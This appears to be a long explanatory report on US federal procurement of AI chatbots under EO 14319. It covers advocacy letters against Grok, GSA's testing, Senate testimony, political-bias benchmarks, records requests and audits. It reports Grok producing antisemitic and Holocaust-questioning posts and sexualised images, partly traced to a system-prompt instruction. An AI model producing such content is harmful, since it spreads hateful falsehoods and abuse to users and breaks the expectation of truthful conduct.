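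According to Nolan, some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved" to open ones that the framework doesn't cover. In that case the review would affect sales even if no contracting officer required it, because private buyers would ask about it. Others think the exemption will help open developers, who face no delay and no limits on using their own models. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the customer. A bank that has to justify its suppliers to regulators has more reason to ask about a federal review than a start-up looking for the cheapest model.

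## Testing whether the rule is enforced: Grok and political neutrality

As of early December 2026, no agency had publicly reported removing or correcting a language model under EO 14319. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X and also sells to the government, is the clearest test of whether one will. Advocacy groups have asked OMB three times to take Grok out of federal use, arguing that it breaks the administration's own rules, but agencies have kept using it.

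### The complaints about Grok

In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned how many Jews died in the Holocaust. In July it praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, listed these episodes in a 28 August letter to OMB signed by more than 30 organisations. The letter gives the order's number as 14099, which belongs to a Biden order on Covid vaccination. Axios repeated the mistake, so a search for the correct number can miss both the letter and the Axios report.

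The cause of the July posts matters because the order's neutrality principle covers only judgments that developers build in deliberately. Someone had apparently added an instruction to Grok's system prompt telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims, and xAI later removed it. The company told lawmakers that a code update had accidentally reactivated old instructions, according to Particle News' *White House pushes GSA to restore Grok for federal use*, a digest of other outlets' reporting. Such an accident might not breach the neutrality principle. The truth-seeking principle doesn't require intent, so doubting the Holocaust death toll violates it whatever the cause.

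### How GSA cleared it

xAI lost an early deal with GSA because of Grok's antisemitic posts, according to a Wired report relayed by FedScoop. No other known episode comes as close to an agency refusing a model because of its answers. But the posts appeared two weeks before Trump signed the order, and GSA had changed its mind by late September, when it announced the 42-cent offer.

A GSA official described the checks in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025). The agency's AI safety team tried to reproduce the reported problems in Grok 3 and Grok 4, tested for systematic bias and looked for the cause. It passed the results to the chief data officer's office, which decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. GSA gave no prompts, scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests were. GSA's announcement mentions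 neither the tests nor EO 14319. A July 2026 records request on Grok may reveal more.

The coalition wrote again on 29 October. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) asked OMB to suspend Grok pending a compliance review and to state whether anyone had checked it against the order. It also asked for the test results and an explanation to Congress and the public. GSA and OMB did not answer questions about the letter, according to FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal* (2025). xAI sent the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". Edward Forst, then the nominee to run GSA, had told senators a week earlier that he was open to looking into how the deal came about.

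The third letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), is dated 2 February and followed reports that Grok was producing sexualised images of women and children. In it, the groups also demanded a formal investigation. The images were a grave failure, but they have little to do with political neutrality, and the groups relied mainly on OMB's general risk rules in M-25-21. Those rules are strictest for "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits, so they fit an office chatbot less well. Strangely, the letter does not cite M-26-04, which OMB had issued seven weeks earlier to carry out EO 14319.

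Hickok (2026) wrote in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that nothing had happened by March. Her organisation signed the letters, so she is not a neutral observer, but the facts she gives can be checked. Grok was running on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon platform that more than 3 million people use. xAI's model card for Grok 4 acknowledged political bias but did not explain in any detail what the company had done about it, and the card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". An agency could accept the Grok 4.1 card and still meet OMB's minimum, because OMB does not specify what a card must cover.

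The administration's one reasonable defence is timing. xAI's deal predates M-26-04, and agencies have to amend older contracts only where practicable. That defence ends in March 2027 with the 42-cent offer, because an agency that buys Grok on new terms must then include the principles. The government may rely more on Grok by then. On 29 September 2026, Musk shared a post claiming that Grok helps power America.gov, the new federal website. 24/7 Wall St. repeated the claim in *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026), which cites no source except Musk's repost.

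An essay on the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the government is legally obliged to suspend Grok until it completes a safety review. Even if that is correct, the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The only model the president told every agency to drop was Claude, after Anthropic refused contract terms, and he cited no test of its answers. This unequal treatment may matter more if a developer receives a neutrality notice and sues, because the developer could point to Grok as evidence that officials apply the rule selectively.

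### What Kratsios told the Senate

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified on 10 September 2025, two weeks before GSA announced the deal. The letters rely heavily on his answers, which are recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-284*.

Senator Jacky Rosen described Grok's record and asked him to commit that agencies would not use AI that promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories. He promised to carry out the order. When she pressed him, he said, "The examples that you are giving obviously aren't true seeking and accurate." He added that the order was meant to help avoid such behaviour.

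Senator Edward Markey then read out a post in which Grok claimed that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right", and asked whether this disqualified xAI from federal contracts. Kratsios began with "Yes" but added that the restrictions would apply to models that fell short "as defined by the guidance that has yet to be promulgated". OMB had not written that guidance, so his answer did not determine whether Grok fell short. Markey's evidence was also poor, because a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of how its developer trained it.

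The coalition overstated his testimony. Public Citizen's *GSA's Grok Agreement Invites Chaos, Bias, and National Security Risks* claims he testified "multiple times" that Grok violates the order. The October letter presents another of his answers to Markey as a response to the Grok post, but the transcript shows that he gave it before the post came up, in reply to a hypothetical question about any AI system. The February letter says he "confirmed" that Holocaust denial violates the rules, but neither he nor the senators questioning him about Grok mentioned it.

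He did concede that the reported behaviour fails the truth-seeking standard, but he avoided saying whether the product itself does. Public Citizen's *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* (Branch, 2025) argues that the concession should have led to a pause. At the least, it gave GSA a good reason to publish its test results.

Kratsios revealed more about the order's purpose when he told Senator Eric Schmitt that the government had "a lot of leverage" because developers were so keen to sell to it, and that he wanted truthful models for "the American people". His remarks go further than the order, in which Trump professed reluctance to regulate models in the private market. Lawyers arguing that the rule is really aimed at public speech would want to quote them.

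### Four ways to measure political bias

At the same hearing, Schmitt said his staff had spent the previous hour asking ChatGPT yes-or-no questions. It answered yes when asked whether masks prevent the spread of Covid-19 and no when asked whether God is real. Schmitt took the results as proof of bias. But the order requires models to acknowledge uncertainty, and a one-word answer leaves no room for it. He also did not report asking any questions worded from the other side.

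Researchers and developers have better methods. Meta published figures on refusals in April 2025. In May, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall released a study that used human raters. OpenAI released a test in October and Anthropic released one in November. Both use one AI model to grade another's answers.

| Test | Method | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
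| Meta | Counting refusals | Questions on debated political and social topics | Llama 4 refused under 2%, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3 |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Human raters | 24 models, 30 questions, about 10,000 Americans | On 18 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning |
| OpenAI | Model grader | About 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors |
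| Anthropic | Paired prompts with a model grader | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | Even-handed in 97% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% and 94% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 |

In a **paired-prompt test**, the tester makes the same request twice with the politics reversed, for example an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and one in favour of looser laws, and compares the help each side gets. But reversing the politics does not always produce a fair pair. If one side's claim is false and the other's is true, an accurate model should treat them differently, so the truth-seeking principle can conflict with the neutrality principle.

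The way the test was designed and run helps to explain Grok's 96%, which looks odd beside the coalition's complaints. A model could score near the top by helping equally well with bad arguments from both sides. The test also used Grok 4 without the instructions that governed its account on X. Anthropic competes with xAI, so it had no reason to inflate Grok's score.

Refusals are easy to count, but an answer can be grudging or hostile without being a refusal. Llama 4 did well on Meta's own measure and came last in Anthropic's test seven months later.

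Human raters judge what ordinary users would notice. In the May study, even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in the models of seven of the eight companies tested. But raters tend to see their own views as the centre, and a factual answer that favours one party may look biased to the other. American and German panels would also place the centre differently.

Model graders can score thousands of answers at low cost, but a grader may share the blind spots of the model it checks, especially if the same company built both. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade the answers as well, and the two graders agreed about 90% of the time. This shows that the graders are consistent but doesn't establish that their grades are correct. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any political bias, but most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so the figure is weak evidence about its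 answers to political questions.

All four tests date from 2025, so they do not cover newer models offered to agencies, such as GPT-6 Astra. None covered the version that federal staff use, which has its own instructions and filters.

### A worked example with 400 pairs

Suppose an agency tests its staff chatbot on 400 pairs of prompts, each with a liberal and a conservative version. The numbers below are invented.

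| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Refused both versions | 24 |
| Refused only the conservative version | 36 |
| Refused only the liberal version | 12 |
| Answered both | 328 |

The chatbot refused 60 conservative prompts (15%) and 36 liberal ones (9%), a gap of 6 percentage points. Only the 48 pairs that it treated differently carry information about the gap. If b and c are the two kinds of one-sided refusal and n is the number of pairs, the standard error is:

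√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(48 − 1.44) / 400 ≈ 0.017

The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 2.7 to 9.3 points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the one-sided refusals had been 20 and 12, the gap would have been 2 points and the interval −0.8 to 4.8. That interval includes zero, so it would not support an accusation.

The first result is less certain if the prompts cluster. Suppose the 400 pairs cover only 20 topics, with 20 pairs each, and pairs on the same topic tend to give similar results. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 within topics would widen the interval to about 0.3 to 11.7 points. An agency would do better to test many topics with a few pairs each. It should also run each prompt several times, because a chatbot can refuse a request once and accept it the next time.

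A person should then read the 48 pairs. Some refusals may be grader errors, and in other pairs the conservative version may have asked for something false or abusive that the liberal version did not. If most of the gap remains after this review, it would be enough for a notice under the Pentagon's October templates, and the contractor would have 15 business days to answer. The official could attach the 48 pairs and ask for an explanation.

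A 6-point gap would be weak support for ending the contract because it does not show that the developer intentionally built in a political judgment. OMB has not set a permissible gap, so the seller could argue that 6 points is within the normal range. The seller could also offer an easy fix, such as new standing instructions, and the agency could repeat the test to see whether the gap had closed.

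Because GSA's final clause does not require neutrality, the result would mainly justify asking for documents. But GSA can suspend a model at any time, so an official who wanted to stop using the chatbot would not need the statistics.

### Did the order change the models?

Some of the biggest known changes came too early for the order to have caused them. Meta cut Llama's refusals in April 2025 and presented this as correcting a left-wing lean. In mid-June, Musk objected when Grok answered that right-wing violence had become more frequent and more deadly since 2016. Shapero reports in *Grok drama raises questions about AI regulation* that Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", retrained it and asked users for "divisive facts".

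The New York Times later tried to measure the effect by asking successive versions of Grok 41 political questions from the polling organisation NORC. By 11 July, twelve days before Trump signed the order, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Musk's views are enough to explain the retraining. The later removal of the "not shy away" instruction followed a public scandal.

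It is harder to tell whether the order caused later changes. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 15 days after the order, so it had almost certainly finished most of the training before the order was issued. The model's 30% improvement is therefore weak evidence that the order had an effect, although OpenAI chose to publish the figure afterwards. Anthropic published its test in November, after weeks of public criticism from David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and while OMB was still writing its guidance. The company may have wanted to reassure federal buyers, answer Sacks, win over conservative customers, or do all three.

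Developers also have commercial reasons to be even-handed. Users dislike refusals and lectures, and Westwood and his colleagues found that simply asking a model for a neutral answer made people see less slant. If one instruction can do that, developers had little need to retrain their models for federal buyers.

The order may have affected documentation more than models, by giving developers a reason to publish bias tests that an agency might ask for. Even that is uncertain, because xAI's documentation on bias seems to have shrunk between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1.

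A proper test would run the same prompts on dated versions of each model from before and after July 2025, and compare developers that sell to the US government with those that don't, such as Chinese companies. If only the federal sellers' models shifted, the order would be a more plausible cause, though Trump's election and pressure from users could also explain the change. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

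### If nobody can define neutrality, can a buyer still ask for it?

Many sellers think the requirement is unworkable. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the principles were among the main complaints about GSA's June draft from a group of companies that included Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. Hickok, who wants the government to test models more, gives a technical version of the objection, arguing that every version of a model has its own slant because training data overrepresents some views, every choice of data shifts the answers, and the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

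She also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining whether a statement is true. Even if she is right, a buyer can still check a model's answers against known facts and count the errors.

The same reply works for neutrality, though less neatly. A buyer can write a specification without a theory of neutrality. For example, an agency could require that a chatbot's refusal rates on mirrored requests differ by no more than 3 percentage points on a specified set of topics. Reasonable people would disagree about the topics and the limit, but the seller would know what it had to deliver. Even Corynne McSherry, who worries about the clause's reference to "ideological content", told FedScoop that "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias", as long as contractors and the public can understand the terms.

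The current rules don't meet that standard. Under GSA's final clause, the government may assess a model for bias, truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government", as Will reports, so a seller can't know in advance what the test covers. But if the government published every prompt, developers could train their models to pass. A workable compromise is to publish the method, the limit and a sample of prompts, withhold the rest, and show a seller the prompts it failed when the agency sends a notice.

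Such a standard would still be political, since someone has to choose the pairs, and a new administration could choose different ones. But anyone could run the published part on Grok, Claude and other models, and compare the scores with agencies' decisions to keep or drop each model.

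## Getting the records: audits, information requests and spending data

GSA tested Grok before clearing it for agencies but has published none of the results. Anyone who wants them, or wants to know whether a particular chatbot contract has a neutrality clause, has to get records from the government. Starting with what is already public saves time, because the slower methods are then needed only for what is missing.

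| Source | What it shows | What it hides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment dockets | What sellers and advocacy groups told the agency about a draft rule | Private lobbying, and the agency's reasons for accepting or rejecting a point | Days or weeks |
| Spending databases | The buyer, the seller, the ceiling and the money committed | The wording of the contract, and often the developer behind a reseller | Hours to search, but Pentagon entries appear about 90 days late |
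| AI use inventories | What civilian agencies say they use AI for | Most military and intelligence uses, and anything an agency left out | Hours to search, but the entries can be a year old |
| FOIA requests | Contracts, emails and test results | Anything that fits one of nine exemptions | 20 working days by law, often months or years |
| Court filings | Sworn statements and internal documents | Sealed material, and anything neither side needs to prove its case | Weeks or months after someone sues |
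| Audits | Whether officials followed their own rules | Anything outside the auditors' question | Four to 18 months in the recent AI cases |
| Confidential sources | What officials said in private | Who is talking, and why | Unpredictable |

### Comments, spending and inventories

GSA stopped taking comments on its June draft of the AI clause on 3 August 2026, and Will was reporting on them by 20 August. Researchers can compare the comments with the final clause to see which objections came before a change, but not whether they caused it. The number of comments means little, because one group can collect and submit hundreds, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation did over the Clipper chip.

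USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site, lists contracts by agency and seller and shows how much of each contract's ceiling the government has committed. It doesn't include the text of contracts, so it won't settle the question about the neutrality clause. But it gives the contract number, which makes a FOIA request much easier to fulfil.

Price data needs more caution. GSA's inspector general tried to compare prices for 52 products on GSA's schedule contracts, but the agency's tool found prices from every available source for only 12 of them. GSA's replacement tool found them for 11, according to MeriTalk's *GSA OIG*. Sellers had entered the same product under different names and part numbers. GSA fully accepted one of the six recommendations and partly accepted the rest, arguing that the 2024 data was out of date. The audit covered goods such as picnic coolers, not AI, but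 GSA sells AI through the same schedules.

The savings that GSA claims for OneGov are even harder to check. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) reports that the total had passed $1.6 billion by August. A saving is the difference between what agencies paid and what they would otherwise have paid, and only the first number is in the spending data. The second can't be assumed to be the full price, because many of the people who now have a chatbot for next to nothing would never have had one at that price.

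Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) cites a Brookings Institution count of more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories, 69% more than in 2024. The Washington Post counted nearly 3,000 at 29 agencies. The totals differ partly because the counts cover different numbers of agencies, so comparisons between years should use the same count.

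The inventories are incomplete. The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency had left out a $300,000 pilot with Palantir (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). GAO's auditors used the inventories to choose purchases to study, but had to ask officials which entries involved a contract. An inventory can therefore supply product names to look up in the spending data, but a product's absence from it doesn't prove that the agency isn't using it.

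### A records request on Grok

On 14 July 2026 Public Citizen asked OMB for its records on Grok since January 2023. The letter, Public Citizen's *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI's Use* (2026), covers five kinds of record:

- completed reviews of Grok and decisions on whether it complies with federal rules;
- final guidance on how agencies may use it;
- records of OMB's part in approving its purchase or use;
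- messages passing on OMB's final decisions to GSA, the White House science office and the Pentagon, Homeland Security and Energy departments;
- messages between OMB and xAI.

The letter also lists the places OMB should search, including text messages and Microsoft Teams, and requests a fee waiver. It does not request expedited processing, so it went into the ordinary queue.

Asking for "final" records was clever, because Exemption 5 protects drafts and internal advice that come before a decision. But the letter's opening sentence limits the whole request to "final" records, so a strict official could leave out ordinary emails with xAI. OMB may also have little to hand over, since GSA ran the tests. A reply that OMB had no completed review would still answer a question the advocacy groups have been asking since October 2025. Anyone who wants the test scores should send a separate request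 to GSA.

Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, is the most likely ground for withholding whatever xAI sent to OMB. Officials could also withhold messages about military or nuclear-weapons work under Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and Exemption 3, which covers information protected by another law. Some agencies have withheld more than the exemptions allow. According to a Wired report summarised by Revolving Door Project, the housing department withheld more than 100 records about its use of AI, citing labels such as "draft of AI prompt", which is not a recognised legal privilege.

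The 20 working days ended on 11 August, and a 10-day extension for unusual circumstances would have ended on 25 August. Neither OMB nor Public Citizen appears to have published a reply by early December. This is fairly normal for OMB. America First Legal (2026), a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, asked OMB in December 2025 for records about the Biden administration. OMB acknowledged the request the next day but had sent nothing more by the time the group sued in February. If OMB is slow even with the president's allies, its silence on Grok is weak evidence of a cover-up.

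### Suing for the records

A requester can sue once an agency misses the deadline. Protect Democracy sued even sooner over the secret framework for reviewing AI models before release. It filed its request on 7 August and its lawsuit on 1 September, asking for expedited processing. The order Protect Democracy (2026) proposed to the judge would have required the records by 30 September, along with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it.

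The group's lawsuit got it an index within three months of its request, but none of the records. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but then withheld all 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld the framework under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. It treated its emails to developers as commercially confidential because it had derived the names of the trusted partners from the companies' customer lists. No court had ruled on these claims when Bot Mutiny reported them.

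A White House spokesperson had earlier said of unclassified details, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. But FOIA doesn't exempt unclassified records just because officials would prefer to keep them private. To rely on Exemption 1, the government has to show that it properly classified the record.

Workload doesn't explain the refusal. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that answered Protect Democracy, had 239 overdue requests at the end of March 2026, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026). Over the next three months it received 13 requests and processed 110, and the backlog fell to 144, according to its report for that quarter (2026). A request counts as processed even if the office released nothing.

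Some White House bodies may not have to answer FOIA requests at all. On 13 October the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case over records of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, according to Scripps News' *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records* (2026). Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute* reports that the dispute is over the suing watchdog's right to gather evidence on whether DOGE counts as an agency under FOIA. A ruling for the government could make it harder to get records from similar bodies, possibly including the new Super Intelligence Force.

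Court filings in other disputes are usually easy to obtain and can contain records that nobody would get through FOIA, such as the emails in Anthropic's case. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy's page on its lawsuit, links to the group's motion and six sworn declarations.

Advisory panels are another source of records, because a 1972 law generally requires them to open their meetings and papers to the public. Three watchdog groups sued under that law on 2 November over Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future weapons technology that Elon Musk helps to lead. Three weeks later a judge called the panel "entirely opaque" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its messages, drafts and recordings, though not to release them (IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026)).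 Musk's company xAI sells to the Pentagon, so the papers could matter to anyone studying AI contracts.

### GAO's study of 13 purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published on 13 April as GAO-26-107859, is the most detailed public audit of how the government buys AI. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis requested it. Auditors spent 18 months reviewing 13 purchases: four each at the Defense and Homeland Security departments, three at Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials in charge.

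None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI, and officials said their policies didn't require them to. In January 2023 VA dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. Nobody wrote up the lessons, although VA was buying other AI for suicide prevention. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage confused different types of homes but didn't document the problem, and FEMA then kept the seller for another year.

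The officials had learned about contract terms, often from their own mistakes. The team running Maven, a military system that analyses images to find possible targets, could not hold early contractors to account because the contracts lacked clear requirements. FEMA bought a planning tool through an existing contract to save time, but then could not make the seller test the tool after the award. Agencies could easily repeat both mistakes with a neutrality clause, which is of little use if the contract gives them no right to test.

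GAO recommended that four agencies each require their staff to collect lessons, including good contract clauses, and send them to a shared repository that GSA runs. All four agreed, and Homeland Security promised to update its guidance by July 2026. OMB had promised to put sample terms for the Unbiased AI Principles in the same kind of repository. If agencies don't contribute, each contracting officer has to work out usable clauses alone.

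The audit also contains facts that spending databases don't record, such as rejected offers. For example, the Army turned down targeting software offered at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million annually.

GAO says the 13 cases in its audit don't represent all federal purchases. The newest contract dates from February 2025, five months before EO 14319, so the audit can't show whether agencies are using the neutrality terms. GAO also checked the agencies' policies as they stood in September 2025, three months before OMB's deadline for updating them.

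### What inspectors general have found

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the VA's inspector general examined the chatbots that the department's medical staff use, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The VA had let clinicians use them without a reliable way to detect errors, or even identify which medical records staff had written with AI. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that managers had compared the chatbots to a search engine. The inspector general rejected this comparison because a chatbot composes new text.

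The inspector general linked the problem to OMB's April 2025 AI memorandum. VA's managers had followed its call to cut bureaucracy but neglected the safeguards it requires for high-impact uses. The same could happen with M-26-04. VA accepted the recommendations, which include evaluating the chatbots as high-impact AI.

The Small Business Administration's inspector general made six recommendations in September 2026. According to Bracken, the agency needs a board to oversee AI, a strategy for generative AI and better labelling of high-impact uses. GAO and members of Congress had already criticised the agency over AI.

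Neither report tested a model for political bias. No inspector general has yet published a review of whether agencies' language-model contracts contain the Unbiased AI Principles. An inspector general could do this with fairly little work by reading a sample of contracts signed since December 2025.

### ProPublica and Microsoft's government cloud

The non-profit newsroom ProPublica investigated how the government's cloud security programme, FedRAMP, approved GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. ProPublica's reporters used internal memos, logs, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

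FedRAMP began reviewing Microsoft's GCC High in 2020 and asked the company for diagrams showing where data is encrypted as it moves between servers. After 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP did not have them, and it ended the review in October 2023. A new director restarted it the next summer. His team got through only two of GCC High's many services and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, largely because much of the government already used it, and included a warning to agencies.

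Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible. John Bergin, the company's main contact with FedRAMP, said the programme had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. But when ProPublica read him the reviewers' conclusions, he called them "pretty damning". GSA, which runs FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High.

A FedRAMP assessment is supposed to be independent, but the seller chooses and pays the assessor. According to an unnamed former reviewer, Microsoft's two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get enough information to assess the product properly. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. Kratos said it "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully check, but acknowledges that FedRAMP put it on a corrective plan. GSA denies that the payment arrangement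 creates an inherent conflict of interest. The outside auditors that companies accepted in the September White House accord could be in the same position if the companies pay them.

FedRAMP has also lost staff. It now has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while approving products at a record pace. Former staff told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that its oversight is now stronger. It also said that FedRAMP's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide.

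In April 2026 ProPublica applied these findings to the government's AI deals. It compared the introductory chatbot prices to Microsoft's offer of a free security upgrade to agencies after a series of cyberattacks. Once agencies had installed the upgrade, switching was expensive, and many ended up paying for the upgrade. A former salesperson said the plan was "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft said its only aim was to answer an urgent government request for help.

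ProPublica's evidence about Microsoft is strong, but it applies to AI only by analogy. ProPublica had no internal documents showing that OpenAI, Google or xAI planned the same thing. The article's point about thin staffing applies more directly, because agencies depend on FedRAMP for AI products too.

### Where the records run out

Other transaction agreements often appear in spending data, as the Pentagon's deals with four AI developers did, but the data doesn't include their text, and readers can't infer it from the FAR's standard clauses. GAO has warned that these agreements can reduce transparency. A FOIA request for the signed agreement is still worthwhile, but a federal law lets the Pentagon withhold companies' proposals for such deals from FOIA requesters for five years.

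When an agency buys an AI model through a cloud company or a contractor, the spending data doesn't show the developer's name, so a search for "Anthropic" would probably miss Claude inside a Palantir product. The agency's AI inventory may name the model, and a requester can use FOIA to ask for the reseller's list of subcontractors and software.

Deals priced near zero may not appear in spending data, because agencies generally don't have to report individual purchases below the micro-purchase threshold. The introductory OneGov orders were far below it. OpenAI's larger orders should start to appear now that it charges by usage, but for Google's Gemini, which is still almost free, the better record to request is the agreement between Google and GSA.

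Classified AI use is the hardest to study from outside. Defense officials showed GAO a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, and GAO chose four for its study. The public can read about those four, but for the rest it relies on congressional committees, inspectors general with security clearance, and leaks.

### Cuts to the watchdogs since 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including those at Defense, VA and the Small Business Administration. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but Trump did not do so. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the firings unlawful but refused to reinstate the eight who had sued. The offices have continued to work under other leaders, and those at VA and the Small Business Administration produced the two critical AI reports, but it is harder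 to know which audits the offices decided not to start.

The cuts also reached the staff who answer information requests and test products. In April 2025 the health department laid off the staff of the FOIA office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Two months later MIT Technology Review reported that Hegseth planned to make deep cuts to the Pentagon office that tests weapons and AI systems before the military fields them.

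In an audit of GSA's buildings division, the inspector general found gaps in all 11 contract files sampled, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Watchdog Finds Gaps in Electronic Contract Files, CUI Controls*. Staff added 956 documents after the auditors asked for them, but some were never found. Officers had been keeping papers in email, network drives and Google Drive because they found the official system slow. The division also lost 49% of its purchasing staff in 2025, and many of them left incomplete contract files behind, FedScoop's *Government's landlord scrutinized for its handling of sensitive contracting information* reports.

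The 11 contracts were for buildings, and the sample is too small to represent the division, let alone GSA's AI purchases. But the GSA unit that reviewed contract files stopped doing so after a 2025 reorganisation. A FOIA officer who searches only the official system could miss a signed clause or a seller's bias documents, so a request for an AI contract should also name email and shared drives, as Public Citizen's letter does.

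## Judging the reporting and its effect

Most people will never see the records behind a federal AI purchase, so they depend on journalists, advocacy groups and lawyers to describe them. Five questions catch most of the mistakes in that work:

- Does the author cite the final text, with its number and date?
- Does the author keep a draft apart from a rule in force?
- Who pays the author?
- Did the author ask the other side, and print the answer?
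- Can a reader see the record?

### One letter, checked line by line

In its August 2025 letter about Grok, Public Citizen cites EO 14099 eight times where it means EO 14319. One of these citations is in a footnote with the right title, date and link, so readers can still find the right order. The White House posts orders without numbers, which may explain the mistake, although the Federal Register had published the number a month before the letter. The copy on the group's website has no correction. OMB also got the order's number wrong in a memorandum, so the mistake is hardly a sign of bad faith.

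Other problems in the letter matter more. The group quotes the order's line about "ideological dogmas" but stops before the words "such as DEI", which makes the order look more even-handed than it is. Its list of Grok's offensive answers includes accusations of violating the Clean Air Act, which concern the gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site, not anything the chatbot wrote. The group also complains of "the lack of any publicly available safety information regarding Grok", but xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, eight days before the letter.

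Public Citizen took its examples from NBC News, NPR, Wired, Politico and other outlets, and it reports no tests of its own. That is reasonable for a letter to an official, and the footnotes let a reader check each story. The group also wrote that, until Congress passes strong legislation, no language model "should be trusted for use by the federal government", a statement that deserved more attention than it got. The group would therefore have opposed ChatGPT or Claude as well, and Grok was the easiest model to argue against.

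None of this affects the group's best point, that no agency had published an evaluation of Grok. OMB could have answered that point with a single document.

### Blurring a draft with a rule

Even good reporters make mistakes. GSA (2026) labelled its June notice on the AI clause "Proposal; request for comments", but Will, FedScoop's reporter on the subject, called it a "proposed rule" in August. On 1 October she described the status of the final text correctly and linked to the memo, and she later added a dated note with GSA's response.

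Five days later FedScoop reported that formal rulemaking "still marches onward", although GSA had not started it. A contractor who read only that article could have thought the last chance to comment had passed. To its credit, FedScoop sought comment from the other side and reported that Palantir and Nvidia did not reply and that Microsoft declined to comment.

### Who pays the critics

A footnote in BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) lists the association's members, who include Microsoft and OpenAI. When BSA told GSA that the Unbiased AI Principles could not feasibly be implemented, it was speaking partly for a developer whose model would be judged under them. The objection may still be right, but it is not independent of the industry.

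Law firms have a milder interest. Pullin and colleagues' alert on the June draft called GSA "responsive to industry input" and urged contractors to use the comment period. Law firms sell help with such comments. FedScoop's publisher sells advertising and marketing services, for which technology vendors are natural customers.

Critics charge that the watchdogs are partisan and that they serve their donors. The first charge has some basis. The 32 groups that signed the August letter included Indivisible, Color of Change and Demand Progress, but no prominent conservative group. In their defence, the signatories hold Grok to the administration's own standard, so a conservative who believes in that standard could make the same argument. Partisanship probably affects which subjects a group picks more than the arguments it makes. America First Legal asked OMB for records about the Biden administration,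 while Public Citizen asked for records about Musk's chatbot.

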